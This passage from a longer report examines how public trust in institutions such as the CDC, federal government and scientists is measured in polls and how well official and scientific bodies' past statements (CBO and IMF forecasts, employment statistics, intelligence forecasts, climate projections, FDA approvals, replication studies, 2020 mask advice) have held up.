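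Two polls asked about the CDC. In January, KFF (2026), a health research organization, asked whether people trusted the agency for reliable vaccine information. CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* reports that the poll sampled 1,426 adults and quotes KFF's president as saying that 85% of Americans had trusted the agency six years earlier. In March and April, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026) and a partner foundation asked 2,205 adults whether they trusted the CDC's health recommendations.

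People almost everywhere trust scientists more than governments. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* covers 5,111 US adults, and Ipsos (2026) asked people in 31 countries which professions they found trustworthy. In one of the largest studies, Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and about 240 colleagues surveyed nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries in 2022 and 2023. Pearson (2026) describes their results in *The surprising truth about trust in science*.

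| Institution | Answer counted | Result | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| National government, 33 countries | Trust of 6 or more out of 10 | 40% | OECD, late 2025 |
| US federal government | The same | 27% | Partnership for Public Service, spring 2026 |
| US federal government | Does what is right always or most of the time | 18% | Marquette Law School Poll, June 2026 |
| FDA | A great deal or quite a lot of confidence | 26% | Marquette Law School Poll, June 2026 |
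| CDC | At least a fair amount of trust on vaccine information | 47% | KFF, January 2026 |
| CDC | Trust its health recommendations somewhat or a great deal | 50% | Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, March–April 2026 |
| Scientists, US | At least a fair amount of confidence that they act in the public's best interests | 77% | Pew Research Center, published January 2026 |
| Scientists, 31 countries | Trustworthy | 57% | Ipsos, published September 2026 |
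| Scientists, 68 countries | Average of 12 questions, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | Cologna and colleagues, 2022–23 |

### What the answers measure

None of these pollsters asked how often an institution's statements prove right. The phrase "do what is right" covers taxes, wars and pandemics, and a person can think a government's statistics are accurate and its policies wicked. Pew's question about scientists is mostly about what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence. KFF's question, about reliable information, comes closest to measuring calibrated trust. Cologna and her colleagues took the most care, with separate questions on competence, integrity, openness and benevolence, and respondents rated scientists lower on openness. All these answers are impressions, and few people have ever compared an agency's old statements with what happened later.

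Respondents' own situation explains much of the variation in trust. The OECD (2026) found that trust was 47 percentage points higher among those who felt they had a say in politics than among those who felt they didn't. That feeling matters a good deal in a democracy, but it has little to do with whether a statistical office has counted the unemployed correctly. People can judge public services for themselves, but their experience of those services was only slightly associated with trust in the national government.

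People's trust in an institution probably also depends on how much they like what it does. The Liberal Patriot's *How Can Government Serve the People When So Few Trust It?* (2026) reports that in early 2026 only two federal agencies had the trust of most Americans: the National Park Service (57%) and NASA (52%). Both are good at their jobs, but people also enjoy parks and rockets more than paying taxes.

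Some people trust institutions in general and others don't. Marquette's pollsters calculate net confidence by subtracting the share of people with little or no confidence in an institution from the share with a lot. The FDA scores +39 among people who trust the federal government most of the time and −42 among those who never trust the government. The second group also gives negative scores to local schools and to colleges, which the federal government doesn't run. Of the 18 institutions, only their own doctor gets a positive score from this group. So a low rating for the FDA may reflect a bad opinion of institutions in general rather than a particular view about how the agency reviews drugs.

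The global figures for scientists have the same problem. The 68-country survey found that trust in scientists was highest in Egypt and lowest in Albania, and well below Nigeria's level in Japan and France. The questions were about scientists in general, so people in all these countries were largely rating the same body of work. Mede suggests that people in some African countries may rate scientists highly because they compare them with governments they consider corrupt.

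### Trust after an election

Political scientists have long observed a winner effect, in which people trust the government more when their own party runs it. In May 2024, under President Biden, 35% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans trusted the government in Washington. By September 2025, under President Trump, the figures in Bell's series were 9% for Democrats and 26% for Republicans. These changes partly cancelled out, so the national figure fell only from 22% to 17%.

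By then the government had changed in many ways, and some of that swing could have been a reaction to what it did. Marquette polls often enough to help separate the two explanations. Between its early December 2024 poll and one that began on 27 January 2025, a week after the inauguration, trust in the government fell from 28% to 10% among Democrats and rose from 17% to 23% among Republicans. The agencies had hardly had time in those eight weeks to publish anything new, let alone build a different record of accuracy.

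A change in trust between the election and the inauguration, while the old administration was still in charge, would be even stronger evidence. Democrats' trust fell from 37% in October to 28% in December, but it had been 30% in July, so the October figure may just have been a high reading.

The effect extends to institutions other than the White House. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that in June 2026 Republicans were on average 13 points more confident than Democrats in a set of core institutions, a record gap. Gallup concludes that Americans' confidence now "varies with who holds political power".

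The CDC is a harder case because its work did change. It rewrote its page on vaccines and autism and cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children. Trust in its health recommendations fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats in a year, according to the de Beaumont Foundation (2026), Harvard's partner in the poll. Democrats who lost trust in the agency might have been reacting to the new president, the new advice or both, and the percentages would look the same in each case. Over the same year, trust in state health departments fell from 80% to 66% and in local ones from 82% to 70%. Most of those departments had not changed their position on vaccines, so at least part of their loss of trust was probably a reaction to events in Washington.

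Trust can also fall among supporters of the party in power. In a Fox News poll of June 2026, reported by The Daily Beast (2026), 63% of Republicans said they did not trust the federal government, up from 48% a year earlier, with a Republican president in office throughout. Trust responds to events, but a poll rarely shows which events, or whether any of them concerned the accuracy of official statements.

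### How the wording moves the numbers

In May 2026 two pollsters asked almost the same question about trust in the government within days of each other. Marquette offered the answers "always", "most of the time", "only some of the time" and "never", and 21% chose "never". The Napolitan News Service (2026) polled registered voters, and 31% chose its lowest option, "rarely or never". The populations differ a little, but most of the ten-point gap probably comes from adding the word "rarely".

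Survey results also depend on what the institution is called. In June, 61% of Americans told Gallup (2026) that they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military. In February, 35% rated the Department of Defense as trustworthy in YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026). Respondents may think of soldiers when asked about the military, and of officials and contractors when asked about the Department of Defense.

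The threshold a pollster sets for counting someone as trusting can affect which party seems to have changed its mind. In AP-NORC's polls, the share of Republicans with at least a moderate amount of trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Strong trust barely changed among Republicans, from 8% to 9%, but fell from 30% to 12% among Democrats. The OECD's 40% depends on a similar choice, because it excludes the 15% of people who answered exactly 5 out of 10. Including them would put the trusting group in the majority.

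The two CDC polls disagree more seriously, because they differ on which party trusts the agency more. Their overall results are only three points apart, but KFF found more trust among Democrats (55%) than among Republicans (43%). In the Harvard poll, 34% of Democrats and 47% of independents trusted the agency's recommendations, so Republicans must have been well above the overall 50%. KFF had asked about reliable information, and Harvard asked two months later about recommendations. People may still believe the agency's data after they have stopped taking its advice, which would be reasonable, but an assistant that had read only one of these polls would be wrong about which party was more trusting in the other.

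### Comparing trust with the quality of government

Several projects try to measure the quality of a country's institutions without relying mainly on public opinion. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of country specialists to rate features such as judicial independence and government censorship. It aims for at least five specialists per rating and uses a statistical model to combine their answers, allowing for some raters being stricter than others. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which Stoker, Jennings and Norris used to classify countries, combine dozens of existing surveys and expert ratings into six scores, including government effectiveness and control of corruption.

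People's trust in institutions matches the institutions' quality to some extent, depending on what people can find out. In *In Praise of Skepticism*, Norris compared survey answers from more than 100 societies with measures of performance, and concluded that trust follows performance best in open societies, where people can learn how their institutions are doing. In *Institutional Trust, Education, and Corruption* (2012), Armen Hakhverdian and Quinton Mayne found that better-educated Europeans trusted institutions more than other people did in countries with little corruption, and less in corrupt countries. This is what one would expect if education helps people notice how an institution behaves.

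Censorship makes surveys a poor guide to an institution's reliability because it hides failures from the public and makes people afraid to tell a pollster what they think. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested the second effect in China in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). When they asked people directly, more than 90% said they supported the Communist Party. They also ran a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Some people get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' average counts shows how many agree with it. By this method support was between 50% and 70%, which they consider an upper limit. An assistant that treated the direct answers as a measure of reliability would rank Chinese official bodies among the most reliable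 in the world.

The opposite mismatch appears in well-run democracies. A majority trusted the national government in only eight of the 33 countries the OECD surveyed. Mexico was one of the eight, at 53%, but Denmark and Germany were not. Transparency International's index of perceived corruption has ranked Denmark least corrupt, or joint least corrupt, every year since 2018, while Mexico came about 140th out of 180 in 2024. The survey method may explain part of this. Mexico's national statistical institute interviewed people face to face, and only in cities, while nearly everyone else answered online, where it's easier to criticize the government than in front of an official interviewer. Danes may also expect more of their government, and the OECD defines trust as a belief that an institution will meet one's expectations.

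Public confidence and expert assessments can also move in opposite directions. Fox 29's *New poll shows where global confidence in key institutions stands* describes Gallup polling in about 140 countries, in which median confidence in the military, courts, elections and banks was higher in 2025 than 20 years earlier. V-Dem's specialists recorded a global decline in democracy over much of the same period.

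When the public and expert raters disagree, the experts could be the ones who are wrong. Their ratings are also opinions, and they read the same news as each other. Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued in *Growth and Governance* (2007) that raters give a government better marks for effectiveness when its economy has recently grown, whatever its officials have done. The indicators' creators disputed this. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at measures that require less judgment, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline in democracy. They suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers replied that modern autocrats weaken democracy in ways that such measures miss, and that they had found no general drift among their raters.

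Another problem with comparing the World Bank's indicators with public trust is that some of the data behind them comes from trust surveys. The rule of law score, for example, has drawn on Gallup's questions about confidence in the police and the courts, so any agreement between that score and public trust is partly due to the survey answers already included in the score.

For an assistant, the main drawback of both projects is that they score countries rather than individual institutions. The United States gets a single score for government effectiveness, so the weather service, the tax authority and the CDC all share it. The scores on censorship and judicial independence are probably the most useful for judging a statement, since they help show whether anyone could have exposed it if it were false.

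An audit examines a single institution, and its findings can differ sharply from that institution's reputation. The US Department of Defense failed every full audit of its accounts from the first in 2018 to the eighth in December 2025, yet the military is the most trusted public institution on Gallup's list. Government auditors have approved the US tax agency's accounts every year for more than two decades, but YouGov found that more people distrust the agency (31%) than trust it (26%). Clean accounts are only modest evidence that an institution tells the truth about other subjects, but auditors have at least examined records that most poll respondents have not seen.

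### People who trust the chatbot more

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that studies how the public could help govern AI, surveyed about 1,000 people around the world in each of several rounds in 2025. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. CIP bases this claim on a question about whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their representatives do, which isn't quite the same as trusting AI more. Of the institutions and people CIP asked about, respondents trusted only public research institutions and family doctors more than chatbots.

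Chatbots look much less popular in other surveys. AP-NORC found that only 7% of Americans had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in chatbots for information about the government, the lowest of 15 sources. In the Ipsos survey, 23% called them trustworthy and 40% untrustworthy. But Enock and Margetts (2026) found in *Large Language Models in the UK* that 63% to 70% of 2,002 British adults trusted chatbots' information at least "somewhat" on subjects such as health, elections and public services. Respondents trusted experts more than chatbots, and newspapers and television less.

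"Somewhat" is a much weaker answer than "quite a bit", and the British respondents came from an online research panel on which 93% had used a chatbot. A 2026 Ipsos study found that 58% of people in the whole country had used one. CIP's finding is also weaker evidence of enthusiasm for AI than it seems, because so few people trust politicians. Only 13% of people in the Ipsos survey found politicians trustworthy. Chatbots scored ten points higher, but most people still did not call them trustworthy.

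This makes it more important how an assistant forms its view of institutions. In the AP-NORC poll, 11% of Americans got information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day, about the same share as got it directly from federal agencies (12%). Some people who would never believe an agency's own website now get what the agency says from an assistant, along with the assistant's opinion of it. If that opinion came from polls, the assistant would be presenting the public's own view as an independent judgment. A fall in public trust would make the assistant's answers more skeptical, which could lower trust further even if the agency had made no new mistakes.

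### What a model can use

Surveys are the right source for questions about public opinion. If someone asks whether Americans trust the CDC, an assistant should give a percentage, along with the survey's date and wording. Grok's remark that some people had come to trust the agency less belongs in an answer to that question.

Opinion surveys are weak evidence about an institution's performance. Suppose that 40% of unreliable agencies lose public trust in a given year, and that 30% of reliable ones do too. If an assistant thinks an agency is 50% likely to be unreliable and then learns that public trust in it has fallen, it should raise that estimate to 57%. The assistant would then have reason to check the agency's work, but little reason to disbelieve its next statement.

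The best argument for taking surveys more seriously comes from research on news. In *Fighting Misinformation on Social Media Using Crowdsourced Judgments of News Source Quality* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked ordinary Americans how far they trusted 60 news sites. When Democrats and Republicans were given equal weight, the ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. So a politically balanced crowd can tell an established newspaper from a site that invents its stories. Telling a careful regulator from a slightly careless one is much harder. The crowd also did far worse when the researchers left out ratings from people who didn't know a site. Unfamiliarity had been a useful signal, because obscure sites are often bad, but it can't help with the CDC, which nearly everyone has heard of. A survey should count for more when the people answering have used the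 institution's services, or when trust falls in both parties at once.

Surveys are most useful to an assistant for predicting what a reader is likely to doubt. In the AP-NORC poll, 55% of Americans thought the president's political beliefs had a great deal or quite a bit of influence on the information the federal government provides, but only 26% thought the same of agency employees' beliefs. Many people who distrust an official figure apparently suspect interference from above more than bias among the staff who produced it. In addition, 60% said they were very likely to consider information factual if it is based in data, and only 19% if federal agencies have verified it. A user who doubts the unemployment rate will therefore benefit more from learning how the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects it, and whether the White House can change it before publication, than from being reminded that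 it is official. The assistant should report the same rate to every user, whichever party they seem to support.

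## How often have official and scientific bodies been right?

Official and scientific bodies have usually been right about what they can count and about trends that change slowly. They have done much worse at predicting sudden changes. Researchers have checked several thousand of these bodies' past statements against later evidence, and a few agencies score their own.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. Random errors fall on both sides of the truth and roughly cancel out, so a reader who knows their usual size can only allow for a wider range of outcomes. If the errors fall mostly on one side, which statisticians call bias, a reader who knows this can correct for it.

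### Forecasts of the economy

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget and economic projections for the US Congress, regularly compares its old forecasts with the results. CBO (2023) found that its two-year forecasts of economic growth since 1980 had an average error of almost zero, because overestimates and underestimates roughly cancelled out. But the typical forecast was wrong by a percentage point a year, which is a lot for an economy that usually grows by 2% or 3%.

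CBO's forecasts of interest rates were biased upward. Over five-year periods, it overestimated the rate on three-month Treasury bills by an average of 1.2 percentage points, largely because rates kept falling for longer than it expected. But the average forecast from about 50 private forecasters was 1.3 points too high. Overall, CBO was about as accurate as the private forecasters, and as accurate as the White House or slightly better, so someone who distrusted its forecasts would have had nothing clearly better to use.

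CBO also uses its past errors to show how uncertain its new forecasts are. In February 2023 it expected growth to average 1.9% a year over the next five years. Based on its record, it estimated a two-thirds chance that the true figure would be between 0.6% and 3.1%.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes conditional budget projections. It has to assume that current laws will stay in force, and it doesn't try to predict major changes in administrative policy. Its June 2024 projection of 2025 revenue was 6% too low, according to CBO (2026), which is about its average error since 1983. Customs duties brought in $195 billion instead of the projected $76 billion, mainly because the Trump administration raised tariffs. Without customs duties, the error was 4%. The 4% error is the better measure of how well CBO understands the tax system, but people who relied on the projection to know how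 much revenue the government would collect were still off by 6%.

The clearest bias is in forecasts of recessions. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined growth forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. The data covered 1,306 country-years (one country in one year), and the economy shrank in 153 of them. In April of the year before, the IMF had forecast only 6 of these recessions. In October of the recession year itself, it was still forecasting growth in 40 of them.

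The IMF rarely forecast a recession that did not happen, doing so only 14 times in its April forecasts for the following year. Its forecasts of growth at that point were right 89% of the time, but always predicting growth would have worked about as well, since economies avoided recession in 88% of the years in the sample. By October of the year being forecast, the IMF's forecasts of growth were right 97% of the time and its forecasts of recession 81% of the time.

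Private forecasters missed almost exactly the same recessions as the IMF, although political pressure could make an international lender slower to forecast them. Both groups also underestimated booms, which An and colleagues take as some evidence that forecasters lacked information or good enough models, rather than the incentive to give bad news. An and colleagues found that forecasters revised their numbers too slowly, but *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts* (Aktuğ and Rezghi, 2025) found that the IMF overreacts to news, though less to bad news.

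Missed recessions also make long-range forecasts too optimistic. Forecasters leave recessions out because one is unlikely in any particular year, but one is fairly likely over five or six years. In a 2015 review, CBO found that its six-year revenue projections had been 5.3% too high on average, partly for this reason. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found little bias in the IMF's forecasts for the current and next year between 2004 and 2017. Three to five years ahead, the forecasts for the median country were about half a percentage point too high, and for nearly half of all countries, average past growth would have been a more accurate forecast.

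### Official statistics and their revisions

Statistics describe what has already happened, so they are usually more reliable than forecasts. But statistical offices publish their first figures before all the data have arrived. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates employment every month from a survey of employers. Once a year it checks the total against unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly every job. In September 2025 the bureau announced a preliminary correction of 911,000 jobs for March of that year. This was unusually large, but still only 0.6% of the total. The average correction over the previous decade was 0.2%.

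News reports usually give the monthly change in employment, and a small error in total employment can be a large error in that change. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of job growth in May and June from 291,000 to 33,000. The 258,000 jobs it removed were less than 0.2% of all US jobs but almost 90% of the growth it had reported. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner that day and claimed, without evidence, that she had rigged the figures. The bureau had published the correction itself, and it revises its estimates every month as late survey responses come in.

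First estimates can also understate a crisis. In January 2009 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that the economy had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. It later revised the figure to more than 8%.

Anyone scoring a forecast has to decide which version of a statistic to compare it with, and the choice could change whether the forecast counts as right. CBO scores its economic forecasts against the latest data. Celasun and colleagues use the figure that the IMF published in the autumn of the following year, so that later revisions don't count as the forecaster's errors.

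### Intelligence forecasts

Intelligence agencies seldom let outsiders see enough of their work to score it, but *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Experts on each subject then determined what had happened.

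The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for forecasting the average rate of occurrence for every event. Their main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that making the forecasts more extreme improved them, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%. The analysts were most cautious about hard questions and those that mattered most to policymakers.

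This record is much better than that of the political experts in earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who doubted that the two were comparable. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) replied in *Judging political judgment* that 96% of the Canadian forecasts looked less than a year ahead, while many of those in his research looked five or more years ahead. The experts who rated the questions' difficulty already knew the answers, which can make a question look easier than it was. Tetlock and Mellers also objected that the Brier score penalizes a missed war no more than a false alarm of the same size, so an analyst whose only error was to miss a world war would have an excellent average.

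The Canadian record is therefore good evidence about short-term forecasts, but it has little bearing on claims about hidden facts. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. That claim was about the present and relied on secret and partly fabricated reports, and analysts who are good at predicting wars aren't necessarily good at detecting a lying informant.

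### Climate projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues, compared 17 projections of global temperature with later measurements. Climate scientists had published the projections between 1970 and 2007, some of them in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Ten of the 17 matched the observed warming within the margin of uncertainty.

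A climate model calculates how much the world will warm for a given amount of greenhouse gas, but the modelers have to assume how much gas people will emit. When Hausfather and his colleagues corrected for wrong assumptions about emissions and other outside influences, 14 of the 17 projections matched observed warming. The best-known miss was the middle scenario that the NASA scientist James Hansen published in 1988. It overestimated warming by about 50%, mostly because it assumed higher levels of methane and other gases than occurred.

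Seventeen projections is a small sample, and they were not independent, since later modelers built on earlier work. Some were too high and others too low, so the record does not support the claim that climate scientists routinely exaggerate warming. But the record covers only the global average, and a projection of rainfall in one region could be far less reliable.

### Drug approvals

The FDA approves a drug when it judges that the benefits outweigh the known risks. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that 32% of them had a safety problem serious enough to prompt new action. Manufacturers withdrew three for safety reasons. The FDA added 61 boxed warnings, its most serious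 kind, and issued 59 other safety communications.

How good this record is depends on which of the FDA's claims is judged. Only about 1% of the approvals were wrong if the claim is that the drug should be on sale, but about a third were wrong if the claim is that the label lists all the serious risks. A patient who asks an assistant whether a new drug is safe probably wants to know about both.

The size of the trials explains much of the difference. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, notes that most of the trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a side effect harms one patient in 5,000, a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people has an 82% chance of missing it. The FDA may therefore judge the evidence correctly and still have to add a warning years later. Downing's team counted only new dangers, so their study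 can't show how often the FDA exaggerated a risk, as it did with varenicline, a drug that helps people quit smoking. The FDA removed the drug's boxed warning about psychiatric effects in 2016 after a large trial.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) that the FDA had approved on early evidence between 2011 and 2020. This newer figure is higher than the one from Downing's team, but it includes ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing's team didn't count. Only six of the drugs received a new boxed warning, and manufacturers withdrew two for safety reasons.

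### Medical practices and guidelines

Doctors sometimes adopt a treatment before anyone has tested it properly, and a later trial finds that it doesn't work. Vinay Prasad and colleagues looked for such reversals in *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), a review of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) contradicted it, 138 (38%) supported it and the rest were inconclusive.

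*Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, a review of how doctors abandon treatments, cites the 40% as evidence that reversal is common. But the figure doesn't show how much of medicine is wrong, because researchers tend to re-test practices they already doubt, and a leading journal is more likely to publish a surprising result. The true rate across all practices could be much lower, and nobody has tested a random sample to find out.

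Other counts show how much the choice of trials matters. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 reversals in more than 3,000 trials, or about 13%, but many of those trials tested new treatments and so could not have produced a reversal. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covers cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, found 64 reversals in 495 trials, also 13%, but all of these trials tested established practices. For 41 of the 64, nobody had yet combined the results of several trials to confirm the finding.

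In a 2014 study, Mark Neuman and colleagues looked at official medical recommendations rather than common practice. They took 619 recommendations of the strongest class from American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines and checked the next edition of each guideline. The two bodies had kept 80%, downgraded or reversed 9%, and dropped 11% without replacing them. They kept about 90% of the recommendations based on several randomized trials, but only 74% of those based on expert opinion or customary care.

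Keeping a recommendation doesn't prove it was right, since the same two bodies decided what to keep. But an assistant can still use the difference between 90% and 74%, because these guidelines print the level of evidence beside each recommendation.

### Published papers

When a journal publishes a paper, a few reviewers have judged the work worth publishing, usually without repeating any of it. The journal doesn't vouch for the paper's conclusion as a medical society vouches for its guidelines. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of some 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the repeat studies.

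The largest recent test gave a better result, though not a reassuring one. It was part of SCORE, a project funded by the US military research agency DARPA. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives the number of researchers involved as 865. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) re-tested 274 claims from 164 papers in economics, psychology, education and other fields. They counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49% of the papers replicated, while about 40% showed no clear effect and 10% showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern.

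The replications were large enough that small samples can't explain most of the failures. Tim Parker, a biologist who wasn't involved in the project, told the *New York Times* that the low rate agreed with earlier studies (Zimmer 2026). But failure to replicate doesn't prove a finding false. Tyner and colleagues ask whether a replication of a 2009 study of American voters, which used President Obama as an example, should use Obama again or the current president. A different result might mean that the first team was wrong or that the voters had changed.

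They also tried 13 definitions of success, and the share of papers that counted as replicated ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest figure came from pooling the original data with the new data, which favors the original result. A replication rate quoted without its definition could come from almost anywhere in that range.

The original studies tended to overestimate effects. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Part of this drop is a selection effect, because the team re-tested only positive results, and a study that overestimates an effect is more likely to report a positive result. The real effect is therefore probably smaller than the one published in a single new paper, even when the finding is true.

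The IPCC and the heart associations review many studies before they make a statement, and they can discount a result that others have failed to repeat, so the 49% does not mean that half of what scientific bodies say is wrong. A consensus statement can still be wrong if the studies share a flaw or the panel ignores contrary evidence. An assistant would be far too skeptical if it applied the 49% to a consensus statement, and too trusting if it described a single new psychology paper as what "science says."

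### Why records are hard to score

Vague statements are the most common obstacle to checking an institution's record. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report had put the odds at about 30%, but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement. Nobody can say whether such a forecast was right, because it is compatible with both success and failure.

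Scorers usually leave out vague statements, which can make an institution look more accurate than it is. In Mandel and Barnes's study, about 16% of all forecasts had no usable number, and they excluded about 20% of the rest because the outcome was ambiguous. When they added the unclear cases back with middling values, the Brier score worsened from 0.074 to at most 0.097, which did not change their conclusion. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study, covered 3,622 forecasts, of which only 2,013 could be coded.

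Scorers can instead guess what probability a vague report implies, but their own opinions influence the guess. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on a comparison of US intelligence reports with a prediction market, notes that the probabilities people read into the reports correlated strongly with their personal forecasts. A language model that scored old press releases could easily make the same mistake, since it may already know what happened.

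People also remember failures more easily than successes, which makes failures seem more common than they are. Many have heard of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Few could name ten drugs that the FDA approved around the same time and that have caused no scandal. Of the 222 drugs in the count, 3 were withdrawn.

Many of these records come from institutions that graded themselves. CBO scores its own forecasts, and most of the researchers who evaluated the IMF's worked there. Celasun and colleagues left 2009 out of their main results because they considered the global financial crisis essentially unpredictable. Leaving it out makes sense for finding routine faults in the IMF's methods, but someone who relied on the forecasts in 2008 would want 2009 included, and the researchers also reported their main results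 that way. Freedman (2014), in *An Evaluation of Commissioned Studies Assessing the Accuracy of IMF Forecasts*, also checked earlier studies of this kind for the IMF's independent evaluation office and judged their statistical quality very good.

Institutions that don't track their own accuracy may be a bigger problem. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations don't track how accurate their forecasts are. An agency that expects a bad result has little reason to start, so the published records probably make institutions in general look more accurate than they are.

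### The mask advice of early 2020

Advice that turns out wrong may still have been reasonable when an institution gave it, and the early advice on masks shows how hard that is to judge. On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that they were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus", and that a shortage would put health workers and their communities at risk. The CDC recommended cloth face coverings on 3 April. In June the WHO advised governments to encourage masks in places where the virus was spreading widely and people couldn't keep their distance.

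Adams's message contains advice and a factual claim, which need separate scores. The advice to stop buying masks could have been right even if masks worked well, because it depended partly on who should have them first, which is not a question of fact. Whether the claim that masks were not effective is true depends on what "effective" means.

Later trials don't settle the matter. In a Danish trial, 1.8% of people advised to wear surgical masks caught the virus, compared with 2.1% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Bangladesh, a campaign that raised mask-wearing in villages from 13% to 42% reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 9%. The benefit was clear for surgical masks but not for cloth ones. In a 2023 review, Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence, concluded that wearing masks in the community probably made little or no difference.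 Its editor-in-chief then said that the evidence was inconclusive and that it was wrong to read the review as showing masks don't work.

These trials mostly measured the effect of encouraging people to wear masks, and many of those people wore them improperly or not at all. If "not effective" means that a mask gives its wearer no protection, a scorer should probably mark the claim false. If it means that promoting masks would prevent few infections, the claim was arguably close to the truth. The CDC's April advice was for cloth masks, which have the weakest support in the trials, so it doesn't establish that the February claim was wrong.

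It is easier to judge whether Adams was too confident. In February 2020 the evidence came mostly from small, inconclusive trials with other viruses, and officials didn't yet know how often people without symptoms spread the new one. Other experts read the same evidence differently. In March George Gao, the head of China's CDC, said that people in the United States and Europe were making a big mistake by not wearing masks. Adams could accurately have said that officials didn't know whether masks protected the public, and that hospitals needed them more. His flat statement that they were not effective was overconfident, and would have been even if later trials had found no benefit.

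The reason for the error matters too. If officials misjudged weak evidence, the error counts against their record on new diseases. If they overstated their confidence to protect supplies, as Fauci's later explanation suggests, the error is a reason to doubt their other statements during a shortage. A scorer also has to decide how many errors to count, since many health agencies gave similar advice and some were following the WHO.

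### What a reader can expect

| Statement | Number scored | Result | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO forecast of growth over two years | One a year, 1980–2021 | Off by 1 point on average, with almost no bias | Roughly right in normal times, worse around recessions |
| IMF forecast of growth, made the April before | 1,306 | Missed 147 of 153 recessions | Almost no warning of a recession |
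| US employment figures | Ten yearly checks | Total changed by 0.2% on average | A sound total, but a shaky figure for any one month's change |
| Canadian intelligence forecast, mostly under a year ahead | 1,514 | 94% on the right side of 50% | Usually right, and a little too cautious |
| Projection of global temperature | 17 | 10 matched, or 14 after correcting for emissions and other influences | About the right warming for a given level of emissions |
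| FDA approval of a new drug | 222 | 3 withdrawn, 32% with a later safety event | The drug will probably stay on sale, with a one-in-three chance of serious new safety information within about 12 years |
| Strong recommendation in a US heart guideline | 619 | 80% kept in the next edition | Likely to last, especially if several trials support it |
| Positive finding in one social science paper | 164 papers | 49% replicated | About an even chance of replicating, probably with a smaller effect |

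Most of these bodies are American or international, and they publish enough for outsiders to check. Nobody appears to have compiled a comparable record for health advice in the first weeks of an outbreak, police accounts of disputed events, governments' statements about their own misconduct, or most official statements in countries where the state controls the press.

Evidence is also lacking on how often local safety assurances are right. A Flint resident who asked in July 2015 whether the water was safe could not have learned how often a state environment department is right when it says that people can relax, although figures were available on how often the IMF misses recessions.

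## How should a track record set confidence in a new statement?

An assistant can use an institution's track record to estimate how likely a new, unchecked statement is to be true. If 18 of the institution's last 20 statements were correct, 90% confidence is reasonable for an average statement. But that figure can be badly wrong when the statement is surprising or when the institution has something to gain from it.

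### From a record to a rate

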